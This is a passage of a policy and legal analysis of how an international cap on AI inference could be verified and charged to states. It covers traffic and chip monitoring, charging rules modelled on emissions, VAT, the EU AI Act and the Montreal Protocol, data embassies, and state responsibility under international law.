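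### What encrypted traffic reveals

Internet services normally encrypt their connections, which hides the prompt, the answer and the account from anyone watching the network between the user and the provider. An observer can still see the network addresses at both ends, the amount of data sent each way and the timing.

If Portugal's authorities watched the translator's connection, they would see her office send 80 kilobytes to Dublin and receive small pieces of data over the next 20 seconds. An analyst might guess from this rhythm that a language model was writing an answer. But the analyst would not see San Francisco or Johor, because the software maker opens its own encrypted connection to the AI company.

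Someone who could watch traffic both into and out of Dublin might match the two connections by the size and timing of their traffic. This could work if the software maker handled a few requests a minute, but it would be much harder if thousands overlapped. The software maker could also send requests in batches or add meaningless data to hide their size.

The visible address may be domestic even when the model runs abroad. A large provider can receive requests at a server near the user and forward them to distant chips over its own network. For example, a customer who uses AWS's global routing from Frankfurt sends requests to a server in Frankfurt, even if the model runs in another country. The German authorities would see a domestic connection, and the requests would cross the border mixed with other data on Amazon's private links.

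Traffic volume is a poor guide to how much inference took place. At four bytes per token, a megabyte of plain text holds 250,000 tokens. If a provider instead sent each token as a 17-bit number, the size Scher and Thiergart use in their calculations, the same megabyte would hold 470,000, and they expect compression could reduce the size much further. An observer also cannot tell the size of the model from the traffic, or see any text the model writes for itself while working out an answer. A model could write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token reply, and only the reply would cross the border.

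A government also cannot find an offshore inference centre by looking for unusually heavy traffic. Using published figures for the large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s processing input text at full speed take in about 85 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 53 megabits a second, which an ordinary home broadband line can carry. Formatting would add to this traffic, and images or video would add much more, but a text service would not stand out.

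Traffic data is most useful when investigators already know an address. If Portugal knew which servers a foreign provider used, it could estimate how many of its residents connected to them directly. Team Cymru used this method to find users in China connecting to American relays.

### Chips in a non-party

Inspectors cannot enter a non-party's data centres without its consent, so a party has to start with evidence of where the chips went. Sales records can often identify the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which does not try to include smaller sites, covers only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million. For many of the rest, a party might know who owns the chips but not which country they are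 in.

Satellite images help detect the largest sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and an unusual amount of cooling equipment for its size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

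These gaps matter more for an inference limit than for a training limit. At 16 chips per copy, one container could hold six copies of a trillion-parameter model. A hundred containers in different towns could serve 600 copies without fast links between them.

Electricity records could reveal some smaller sites, but a foreign government would need the local power company's help and would have many buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, about the consumption of 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use similar amounts of power. Investigators who find a data centre still cannot tell from its size or electricity bill whether it trains models or runs them, or for whom.

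#### Location checks built into chips

A chip's response time could help to prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, someone who extracted the secret key could put it in another device near the landmark and make the chip appear to be there.

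*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The method could place a chip in Southeast Asia, but Johor and Singapore are so close that small network delays would make it hard to tell which one the chip was in.

A non-party could also block the landmarks, and then a party would know only that the chips had stopped responding. Even a correct location gives no information about the users. A check that confirmed a chip was in Johor would give the same result whether the chip was serving users in Lisbon or Kuala Lumpur.

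#### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People can reveal violations that physical evidence does not. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the methods closest to ready, because they need little or no new technology. They are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

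Unlike a secret training project, cross-border inference may be advertised openly, because a provider in a state outside the agreement breaks no law by serving foreigners. The customer is the one with something to hide, so an accountant at a bank in Lisbon who sees the invoices could be a better witness than an engineer at the foreign data centre. Portugal can also protect the accountant from dismissal.

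Officials in a party could also try to open an account with a foreign provider to see whether it accepted customers from their country. Success would show that the service was available there, but not how many people used it.

### Tracking the model

An agreement could try to control every copy of a model instead of finding every chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to know about all inference on a particular model. The developer would keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop its own staff and government from taking a copy. Inspectors would then know that every answer from the model came from one of those buildings.

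Providers would lose the convenience of copying their models to many regions. The method is also useless for open-weight models and does not cover closed models that a non-party developed.

The same study mentions a more speculative idea, in which most of a model could run anywhere but one small part would run only in a monitored centre. Every request would have to pass through that centre, even if the other chips were in a non-party. The delay could make this impractical, because a model generates tokens one after another and each would need its own round trip. At the 85 to 280 milliseconds measured between Amazon's regions, a 1,000-token answer would take an extra 85 to 280 seconds. Anyone who reproduced the missing part could also bypass the centre.

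### Feasibility ratings and disputes

Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Their time estimates cover both designing and introducing a method. They assume political commitment comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

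| Method | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Evidence about cross-border inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | High, under 1 year | Near-term | Capacity in each party |
| Counting chips on site | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable | Capacity in each party |
| Billing records | — | Currently deployable | Direct customers |
| Workload classification | High, 1–3 years for the sensors | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Type of work |
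| Location by signal delay | High, 2–4 years | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong protection against tampering | Approximate location of chips |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | — | Large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High, under 1 year | — | Possibly users and amounts |
| Tamper-proof monitoring device beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D | Work done on that chip |
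| Keeping weights in a few data centres | Medium, 1–5 years | — | Where a closed model runs |

The methods that could start soonest mostly measure capacity or rely on people. Meters built into chips would count the operations performed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips had them. Even then, the meters would not show the user's country.

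Experts differ partly because they have different cheaters in mind. A company that wants to keep its cloud licence may cooperate with location checks or sensors. Scher and Thiergart instead assume a government that is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating and can take its own chips apart. They suspect that the secret keys in existing chips would not stay secret from such a government. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around both built-in security features and external monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

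#### Limits on network connections

Experts also disagree about limiting the network connections of chips in data centres. Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow cables like those in MIRI's draft could hold back training. They would divide chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. Groups that train a model together have to exchange huge numbers of adjustments to its weights. In their example, conventional training of Llama 3.1 405B would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes a second needed for text. They then assume that better methods could cut the training requirement by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes a second, and suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still slow training about a hundredfold.

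Others doubt that such a limit would last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed a global system of chip controls, as warning that the long-term value of such a limit is "increasingly questionable" as training across distant sites improves. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. These models show that the technology is improving, but they are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so they do not show that Scher and Thiergart's limit would fail today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, five of eight proposals for international agreements, including Al Ramiah and colleagues' own, include some restriction on bandwidth or delay.

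This dispute is about training. Under an inference limit, the slow links would let text through by design, so a data centre could keep serving foreign users. The links might still make it harder to copy a model abroad. One group of chips sending data at 125 kilobytes a second would need 97 days to export a trillion-parameter model of 1.05 terabytes. But a data centre with 10,000 chips would have 78 groups, which could finish in about 30 hours by sending different parts of the model at the same time. If the operator compressed the weights to one bit per parameter, which Scher and Thiergart report as probably feasible, the export would take less than four hours. A party that wanted to keep weights from leaving would therefore also need a limit on the building's total outgoing data.

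A connection just fast enough for text would also block or slow image and video services for users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips through it would take 75 days, so operators would sometimes need a faster connection, and inspectors would have to watch what went through it.

### An accounting example

Suppose an imaginary party called Arden has 100,000 H100s. If they were available all year, they would supply 876 million chip-hours. Arden declares how it used them:

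| Declared use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Inference for users in Arden | 500 |
| Inference for users abroad (served exports) | 150 |
| Training | 100 |
| Idle or under repair | 126 |
| **Total** | **876** |

Inspectors can test several of these figures. If they count 104,000 chips, Arden has left out about 35 million chip-hours of capacity. If power readings suggest only 60 million idle chip-hours, the chips did 66 million chip-hours of work that Arden did not declare. In either case, the inspectors would not know whom the extra work served.

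Inspectors can also compare declarations from different countries. Arden reports exporting 90 million chip-hours to users in Belmar, another party, but Belmar reports importing only 60 million from Arden. The missing 30 million may be a sign of cheating. It could also mean that Belmar's companies failed to report some purchases, or that Arden's providers mistook a relay in Belmar for the real user. At least both governments have records that inspectors can examine.

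Arden attributes its other 60 million chip-hours of exports to users in Corvia, which has not joined the agreement and reports nothing. Suppose 50 million of these served people in Arden. The total would still be 876 million, and the chip count and power readings would still match it. Re-running a sample would confirm only that the work took place. Only the providers' customer records, or someone who knew the truth, could expose the false label. Arden would have a reason to mislabel the work if exports did not count against its limit.

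Imports from Corvia are even harder to detect. Suppose companies in Belmar buy 40 million chip-hours of inference from a provider in Corvia and do not report it. Belmar's declaration would still be consistent, because it covers only chips in Belmar and the work ran on chips elsewhere. If Belmar hid imports from Arden, Arden's export figures could reveal them, but Corvia has filed no figures to compare. Baker and colleagues see a similar weakness in any verification system that leaves out a state with a large supply of AI chips, because that state could rent chips to a party.

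Satellites might also miss the source. About 4,600 H100s could supply 40 million chip-hours in a year, but satellite detection becomes reliable only at more than twice that many chips.

Belmar would have to look for evidence at home, for example by comparing its companies' reports of foreign purchases with bank payments, tax records and network traffic. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the imports would cost $80 million a year. Auditors might well notice the spending if three banks accounted for all of it, but would find it much harder to trace if a million people each spent $80 on subscriptions.

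## Rules for charging cross-border inference to a state

Even if auditors in Belmar found the $80 million that its companies had spent on unreported inference from Corvia, the agreement would still need a rule for which state to charge with the 40 million chip-hours this bought. The provider and its chips are in Corvia, which has no limit, while only the users are in Belmar, which has one.

A charging rule determines which state each piece of inference counts against. The rule can be based on the location of the chips, the seat of the provider's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain), the location of the user, or the place where someone uses the output. Governments already apply similar tests in areas such as emissions, tax and police access to data. A charge only adds to the total that inspectors compare with the state's limit, and does not mean that the state has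 broken the agreement.

### One example under four rules

Take three countries. A and B have joined the agreement and N has not. In one year, their users and providers account for 150 units of inference, where a unit might be a million chip-hours:

| Units | Users | Chips | Provider's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | A | A |
| 40 | A | N | B |
| 30 | N | B | B |
| 20 | A | B | B |

The choice of rule changes both the total and each party's share of it. For now, we assume that people use the output in the country where they asked for it.

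| Charging rule | A's charge | B's charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Provider's seat | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Location of the user | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Place where someone uses the output | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Chips and user together | 120 | 50 | 170 |

A rule based on chips leaves out the 40 units that B's provider serves from N, and a rule based on users leaves out the 30 units that go to people in N. The seat rule counts all 150 units, but only because both providers come from parties. If a company from N also served 25 units to users in A from chips in N, the seat rule would still count 150 of the new total of 175, while the user rule would count 145.

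The last row charges both the state with the chips and the state with the users. It covers all of the original 150 units but counts 20 of them twice, because B's chips serve them to A's users. A request between two parties would then use twice as much allowance as a domestic one, which would discourage lawful trade inside the agreement.

B's charge ranges from nothing to 90 depending on the rule, so B would care a great deal which one the negotiators chose. They could compensate by giving B a larger allowance under the seat rule, but this would not remove the incentive to move chips, head offices or users' accounts to N once the agreement was in force.

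### Location of the chips

Charging inference to the state where the chips are needs the least information. Each party counts the chips in its territory, measures how much they are used and reports the result, without having to find out who sent the requests. A chip can only be in one country at a time, so two parties cannot both be responsible for it.

Countries account for greenhouse gases in much the same way. Under the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a national inventory covers emissions from the country's territory and from offshore areas under its jurisdiction. If a Turkish mill makes steel for a builder in Lisbon, the emissions go into Turkey's inventory. Fuel for international flights and shipping does not fit this scheme well, so countries report it separately and leave it out of their national totals.

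A country can therefore reduce its reported emissions by closing a steel mill and importing the steel. The problem would be worse under an inference limit, because a provider with spare servers in two countries can redirect requests within seconds. If B's provider used chips in N to serve the 50 units it now serves from B, the total in the example would fall from 110 to 60.

The rule covers none of the three routes out of the agreement, since the chips are abroad in all of them. It also puts the whole burden on host states. If Malaysia joined on these terms, its data centres' work for the Chinese market would use up Malaysia's allowance, and the government might prefer to stay out of the agreement and keep the business.

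### Seat of the provider's ultimate parent

The US CLOUD Act shows how a state can apply its law to data that companies store abroad. It grew out of a dispute between Microsoft and the US Department of Justice. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the department asked the Supreme Court whether an American email provider had to obey a warrant for messages within its control "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad". Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Court had ruled. The clause it added, the United States Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the records are inside or outside the United States.

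A clause like the CLOUD Act's in an inference limit would stop an AI company from withholding its usage logs on the ground that they were in Johor. But the CLOUD Act deals only with disclosure, and it applies according to who controls the records, not where the provider's parent has its headquarters. Two companies, or two governments, might each have some control over the same data centre, whereas a charging rule has to assign the inference to one state. The rule would need to trace each provider to its ultimate parent, as the US rule on chip rentals does with customers.

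The seat rule and the chip rule would give very different results. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment value, which the study used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11% of total investment value.

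Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run all of that and 48% of the rest, their share of the world total is about 76%. The United States would then be responsible for roughly half of the world's capacity under the chip rule and roughly three-quarters under the seat rule.

This calculation combines two datasets. The second ends in the third quarter of 2024, includes projects that companies had only announced, and probably leaves out much of China's capacity. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which held 36% of the value. Such gaps would be a problem for the seat rule, because inspectors cannot charge a company's home state until they know which company it is. An operator may also only rent space to the AI provider whose seat counts. If a French company served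 its model from an American company's data centre in Spain, the seat rule would charge France.

The seat rule covers a provider that moves its servers abroad, and a customer who rents foreign chips if the agreement treats that customer as a provider. It does not cover users who call a provider based in a non-party state.

Companies could avoid this rule by moving their headquarters. If the parent of B's provider moved to N, B's charge would fall from 90 to zero even though no chip or user had moved. Registering a new parent company is easy, so the rule would have to depend on where the senior managers work and who controls the shares. Even then, a provider could stay where it is and license its model to an independent company in N.

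### Location of the user

EU value-added tax (VAT) on digital services depends on where the customer is. According to Irish Revenue's *Telecommunications, broadcasting and electronic (TBE) services* (2021), a sale to a business is taxable where the business has its establishment, and a sale to a consumer is generally taxable where the consumer lives. A small EU supplier can charge its own country's VAT if its sales to consumers in other member states are below €10,000 a year. Suppliers from outside the EU do not get this concession.

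An online seller often does not know where a consumer lives, so the tax rules accept two pieces of evidence that do not contradict each other. The list in *Place of Taxable Transactions* includes the billing address, the device's network address, bank details, the country code of a SIM card and the location of a fixed phone line. Suppose a student in Porto has a Portuguese bank card and billing address but connects through a VPN server in the Netherlands. The provider can rely on the two Portuguese items if it judges them more reliable than the network address.

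Most AI providers with paying customers already hold this kind of evidence. Ansari observes that customer checks for training involve a few large, identifiable companies, whereas checks for inference involve huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Providers could manage this volume by following the VAT approach, establishing an account's location and applying it to everything the account does instead of investigating each request.

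The tax rules also cover intermediaries. If a platform authorises the payment or the delivery, or sets the terms of sale, Irish Revenue presumes that it bought the service and resold it in its own name. In the translator example, the AI company in San Francisco would have a customer in Ireland, and the software maker in Dublin would have a customer in Portugal. An inference limit could copy this rule, but it would have to avoid charging both countries for the same tokens. The software maker could subtract the tokens it passed on to Portugal from its Irish total if it could document where they went.

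VAT rules also have a useful default for missing evidence. If a customer gives no VAT number and the supplier is unsure whether it is a business, the supplier may treat it as a consumer and charge the tax. Under an inference limit, a provider that could not show where a user was might have to count that user as a resident of the provider's own country. That country's government would then have a reason to insist on good records.

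These checks do little against a relay in a non-party, because the relay's card and network address will match. If relays in N hid the 40 units that B's provider serves from N to A's users, the user rule would count only 80 units instead of 120. Irish Revenue accepts that complete accuracy may be difficult and asks suppliers for their best efforts. A tax authority can tolerate some lost revenue, but enforcing a ban on dangerous uses leaves less room for error.

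If the records are accurate, the user rule covers all three routes whenever the user is in a party state. Its main gap is inference for users in non-party states. B's data centres could serve users in N without any limit, and a company in A could have its subsidiary in N order the inference.

### Place where someone uses the output

The EU has tried to close a similar gap with Article 2(1)(c) of its AI Act, which extends the law to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for professional purposes.

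The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains the aim with a case in which an EU company hires a contractor outside the EU for a task that involves a high-risk AI system, meaning one that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system in its own country and sends back the result. For example, a bank in Lisbon might pay a firm in a state that isn't party to the limit to rank job applicants with AI. This inference would fall outside the limit under the user rule, because the contractor is the user, but the output rule would count it against Portugal.

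In the numerical example, suppose that 10 of the 30 units for users in N belong to contractors working for companies in A. The output rule would then count 130 units instead of 120.

The law's reach is somewhat unclear because the recital covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article covers output that "is used" there. Data Protection Ireland's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) pointed out this difference before the final text appeared. If a consultancy in N writes an AI-assisted report for a local client, who forwards it to a branch in Milan, the article seems to cover the consultancy, even though it never meant the report to reach the EU.

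Authorities have had little chance to test the rule on the recital's example. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The guidelines explain only how to classify a system and acknowledge that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

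Paragraph 1(c) also refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, not the general-purpose models inside them. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is.

#### Authorised representatives

The EU AI Act gives European authorities someone to contact about a foreign provider. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *Article 22* contains a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems.

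A model provider's representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer questions from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must stop representing it and inform the office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

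A party to an inference limit could require foreign providers to appoint a representative who reports how much inference they sell in the country. This would support both the user rule and the output rule, but only for providers with something to lose there. The EU Act requires a representative to resign if it believes the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act, which alerts the authority to a problem but also leaves it without a contact.

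#### From legal duties to a count

The EU rule determines who has to obey a law, which is an easier question than how many units to charge to each state. Several countries can require the same company to keep good records without contradiction. But if a company runs a model once to write software that it sells in twelve countries, charging all twelve in full would count the inference twelve times, and dividing it by sales would give a figure that changed whenever the company gained a new customer.

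Evidence is also harder to find at this stage. An inspector would need contracts, invoices and the delivered work, and would have to establish that AI had produced it. A contractor in N can have an employee rewrite the text and then describe it as human work. The output rule therefore suits a short list of banned or licensed uses, where officials examine individual projects, better than it suits a cap on total inference.

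The four rules compare as follows for the three routes:

| Rule | Users call a foreign provider | A provider moves its servers | A customer rents chips abroad | Main evidence | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Missed | Missed | Missed | Chip registers and inspections | Move chips or requests to a non-party |
| Provider's seat | Missed | Caught | Caught if the customer counts as a provider | Accounts and ownership records | Move the headquarters or license the model |
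| User | Caught | Caught for users in parties | Caught | Customer records and payments | Use a relay or a foreign subsidiary |
| Output | Caught if the output comes to a party | Caught if the output comes to a party | Caught if the output comes to a party | Contracts and delivered work | Conceal that AI did the work |

### Data embassies

The chip rule assumes that a government can inspect the chips on its territory. A data embassy is an exception. It is all or part of a data centre where the host state gives a foreign state's computers special legal protection.

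Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement of this kind in June 2017. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the government bill asking Luxembourg's parliament to approve it. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, except in a fire or similar emergency. Courts and police cannot search the premises or seize anything there, and Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process.

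Estonia's data embassy remains on Luxembourg's territory, although people often describe data embassies as foreign soil. According to the bill's explanatory note, the centre is legally not an embassy and the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Estonia's computers there have immunity. International and EU law govern Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia wanted a separate agreement because nobody could be sure that a court would treat servers like a consulate.

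The centre's present use does not threaten an inference limit. e-Estonia (2020) describes the centre as a backup for ten important state datasets, such as the land and population registers. Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

But if a foreign state filled such a centre with AI chips, the chip rule would charge Luxembourg for hardware that its inspectors could not count. The agreement with Estonia forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with international law. That would presumably include breaching an inference limit if both states had joined it, but Luxembourg could not enter to check. It could take the dispute to arbitration or end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

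Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law. The law would create three kinds of hub and let data in them stay under the jurisdiction of the owner's home country, according to *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* by the law firm CMS. It would apply to foreign companies as well as governments, so commercial AI services could use the hubs. Public consultation ended on 14 May 2025. As of May 2026, the government had not enacted the law, according to CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

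The draft would give the host more power than Luxembourg has. Pinsent Masons reports that the Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased, or in order to protect safety, national security or sovereignty. The hub's legal protections would normally continue for another 120 days so that customers could move their data. *A new framework for data embassies* by Reed Smith describes 120 days as the maximum for some hubs and mentions an agreed period for others.

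Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 advanced chips to a company owned by the Saudi state before the draft became law, so at least one large shipment did not require legal immunity. Computer Weekly reports that some analysts had expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that US export controls would otherwise have kept out.

An inference limit could charge a data embassy's inference to the guest state, on condition that the guest admits international inspectors. This works if the guest is a party to the agreement. Otherwise the charge would have to stay with the host, or a non-party could run an uncounted data centre inside the agreement's territory. The host would then need to reserve the right to inspect in the hosting agreement to avoid being charged for inference it could not measure.

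### Open-weight models

The seat rule has a different weakness with open-weight models, because a developer may have no connection with the people who run its model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that publishing the weights makes it harder to hold anyone legally accountable. If a hospital in Lisbon runs a Chinese developer's open-weight model on its own servers, charging the inference to China would make little sense, because the developer has no control over how the hospital uses the model.

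European law already has a method for finding a responsible company when a model's developer has excluded the EU market. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer normally counts as the model's provider even if it supplies the model to a company outside the EU that builds it into an application and sells that application in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that built the application counts as the model's provider instead.

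The fallback makes a company responsible only if someone offers a product, so it would not cover a person who downloads a model and runs it privately. The Act also exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, and developers of free, open-source models need not appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. These exemptions reduce the burden on small developers, but copying them into an inference limit would free some of the hardest-to-find operators from the duty to report.

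For charging purposes, the provider of an open-weight model should be whoever runs it on the chips. A cloud company that sells access to the model would count as its provider, and so would the hospital in Lisbon. With this definition, the seat rule can be applied in most cases. For small, undeclared clusters, there may be no record of the operator, the users or the amount of inference, and no charging rule can make up for missing records.

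### A ranked rule

Each single rule leaves some inference uncharged when the state it would charge has not joined the limit. A ranked rule then moves to the next state on a list. It might first charge the state where the chips are. If that state has not joined, it would charge the state where the provider has its seat, and then the user's state.

The closest precedent is the *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It defines a party's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a chemical that one party makes and exports to another counts toward the importer's consumption. Since 1 January 1993, however, the treaty's *Article 3* has barred parties from subtracting exports to non-parties, so those exports count toward the exporter's consumption.

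The same formula works for the 150 units in the example. A makes 60 units on its own chips and imports 60, so its consumption is 120. B makes 50 and exports 20 to A and 30 to N, but may subtract only the 20, which leaves 30. The total is 150, with no gap and no double counting. In effect, the Montreal method charges by user and falls back on the chips when the user is in a non-party. Other orders give the same total but divide it differently:

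| Order | A's charge | B's charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, then chips (the Montreal method) | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Chips, then user | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Chips, then provider's seat | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The order of the tests affects what providers gain by moving. Suppose B's provider shifts the 20 units it serves from B to A's users onto chips in N. Under a rule based first on chip location and then on user location, B's charge falls from 50 to 30 and A's rises from 100 to 120, so B benefits from the move. Under a rule based first on chip location and then on the provider's seat, B's charge stays at 90, so B's government has no reason to encourage the move and can still give the company orders.

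Applying the user rule last would cover the inference that the chip and seat rules miss. The additional 25 units that N's own provider sells to people in A would count against A, because both the chips and the provider are in N. Under the full order of chips, seat and user, a provider could escape the limit only by moving its servers and headquarters outside the agreement and also concealing its users, whereas one of these steps would be enough under any single rule.

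This order also makes the best use of the available evidence. Chip registers would be enough to assign 110 of the 175 units to a state, and the provider's accounts would be enough for another 40, so inspectors would need to locate users for only 25. The Montreal method would require the users' location for all 175. That is manageable for chemicals, which pass through customs in containers, but much less so for inference. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model. A rule that relies on providers' customer records would therefore work best where the provider's own government wanted the records to be accurate.

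The Montreal method makes it easier to recruit new members. If N joined, it would take over only the 30 units that its own people use. Under the order that starts with chips, it would take over the 65 units that run in N, 40 from B's provider and 25 from N's own, even though people in A use all of them. A country that earns money from data centres would need a generous allowance to agree to that.

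A treaty could also limit production and consumption separately, as the Montreal Protocol does. One ceiling would apply to the inference that a party's chips perform and another to the inference that its users receive. The 20 units that B serves to A would appear once under each ceiling, so neither total would count them twice. But neither ceiling would cover inference that a party's company served to non-party users from non-party chips. Including that inference would also require the seat rule.

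## What international law already makes states answerable for

Whichever charging rule the negotiators chose would apply only among the parties. Corvia, the imaginary non-party whose provider sold unreported inference to companies in Belmar, would have no ceiling. If Belmar wanted to complain about Corvia, it would have to rely on general international law, the rules that apply to states whether or not they have joined a particular agreement. Those rules, which long predate language models, make a state answerable for what its own officials do, for some of what companies do on its behalf, and for failing to take reasonable care when activities on its territory seriously harm other countries.

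### Treaties and states that have not joined

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one for it and it expressly accepts in writing. The United States never ratified the Convention, but it treats many of its provisions as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires them to.

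If the United States, China and every EU member agreed to cap inference, a data centre in a country that stayed out could still serve their customers at full capacity, and that country's government would not breach the agreement. This would be true however many states joined, and even if the country never objected to the agreement.

Article 35 allows partial deals. Malaysia might refuse a cap on its data centres but agree in writing to give the parties the names of customers who rent more than a certain number of chips. That one promise would bind Malaysia. It might also be more useful to the parties than a cap, because they could find out too little from outside to check whether Malaysia was keeping to one.

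A treaty rule can bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, but this is difficult. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to divide the seabed by a formula from a 1958 convention, which it had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, disagreed. It looked for wide participation in the convention, including by the states that the rule specially affected, and for evidence that states used the formula because they felt legally obliged to. For a limit on AI inference, the specially affected states would presumably include those that make the chips and host the largest data centres. If several of them stayed out of the treaty, a customary limit would be unlikely to form.

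A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has a weaker duty, under Article 18 of the Convention, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Inviting foreign providers to build a huge inference hub before ratifying might breach this duty, but permitting an ordinary data centre probably would not.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Companies do most of the world's inference, and international law does not normally attribute a company's conduct to its home state or to the state where its servers are. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely heavily on them.

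Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as it is using that authority at the time. The Commission's example is private security firms that work as prison guards. A provider that helps people with their tax returns exercises no public power. A company that a government had authorised to license other companies' chips would be exercising public power when it granted or refused a licence.

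Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua but had not controlled the particular operations in which they were accused of abuses, so it did not attribute those abuses to the United States. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

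By that standard, a government that gives a data centre cheap land and electricity does not become responsible for the inference run there. Even owning the company that runs the data centre is not enough, according to the Commission's commentary. A ministry that ordered a state-owned cloud company to run a certain model for foreign customers would be responsible for that inference.

Under Article 11, a state can also adopt private conduct as its own afterwards. The ICJ did not regard the militants' initial attack on the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act, but it did regard the occupation that way once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it. A trade minister's formal opening of a new data centre falls far short of that kind of approval.

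These articles cover only whether conduct is attributable to a state. For the state to be responsible, the conduct must also breach one of its obligations. If Corvia's own government ran the servers and sold inference to Belmar's companies, the conduct would plainly be Corvia's, but it would not breach a limit that Corvia had never accepted.

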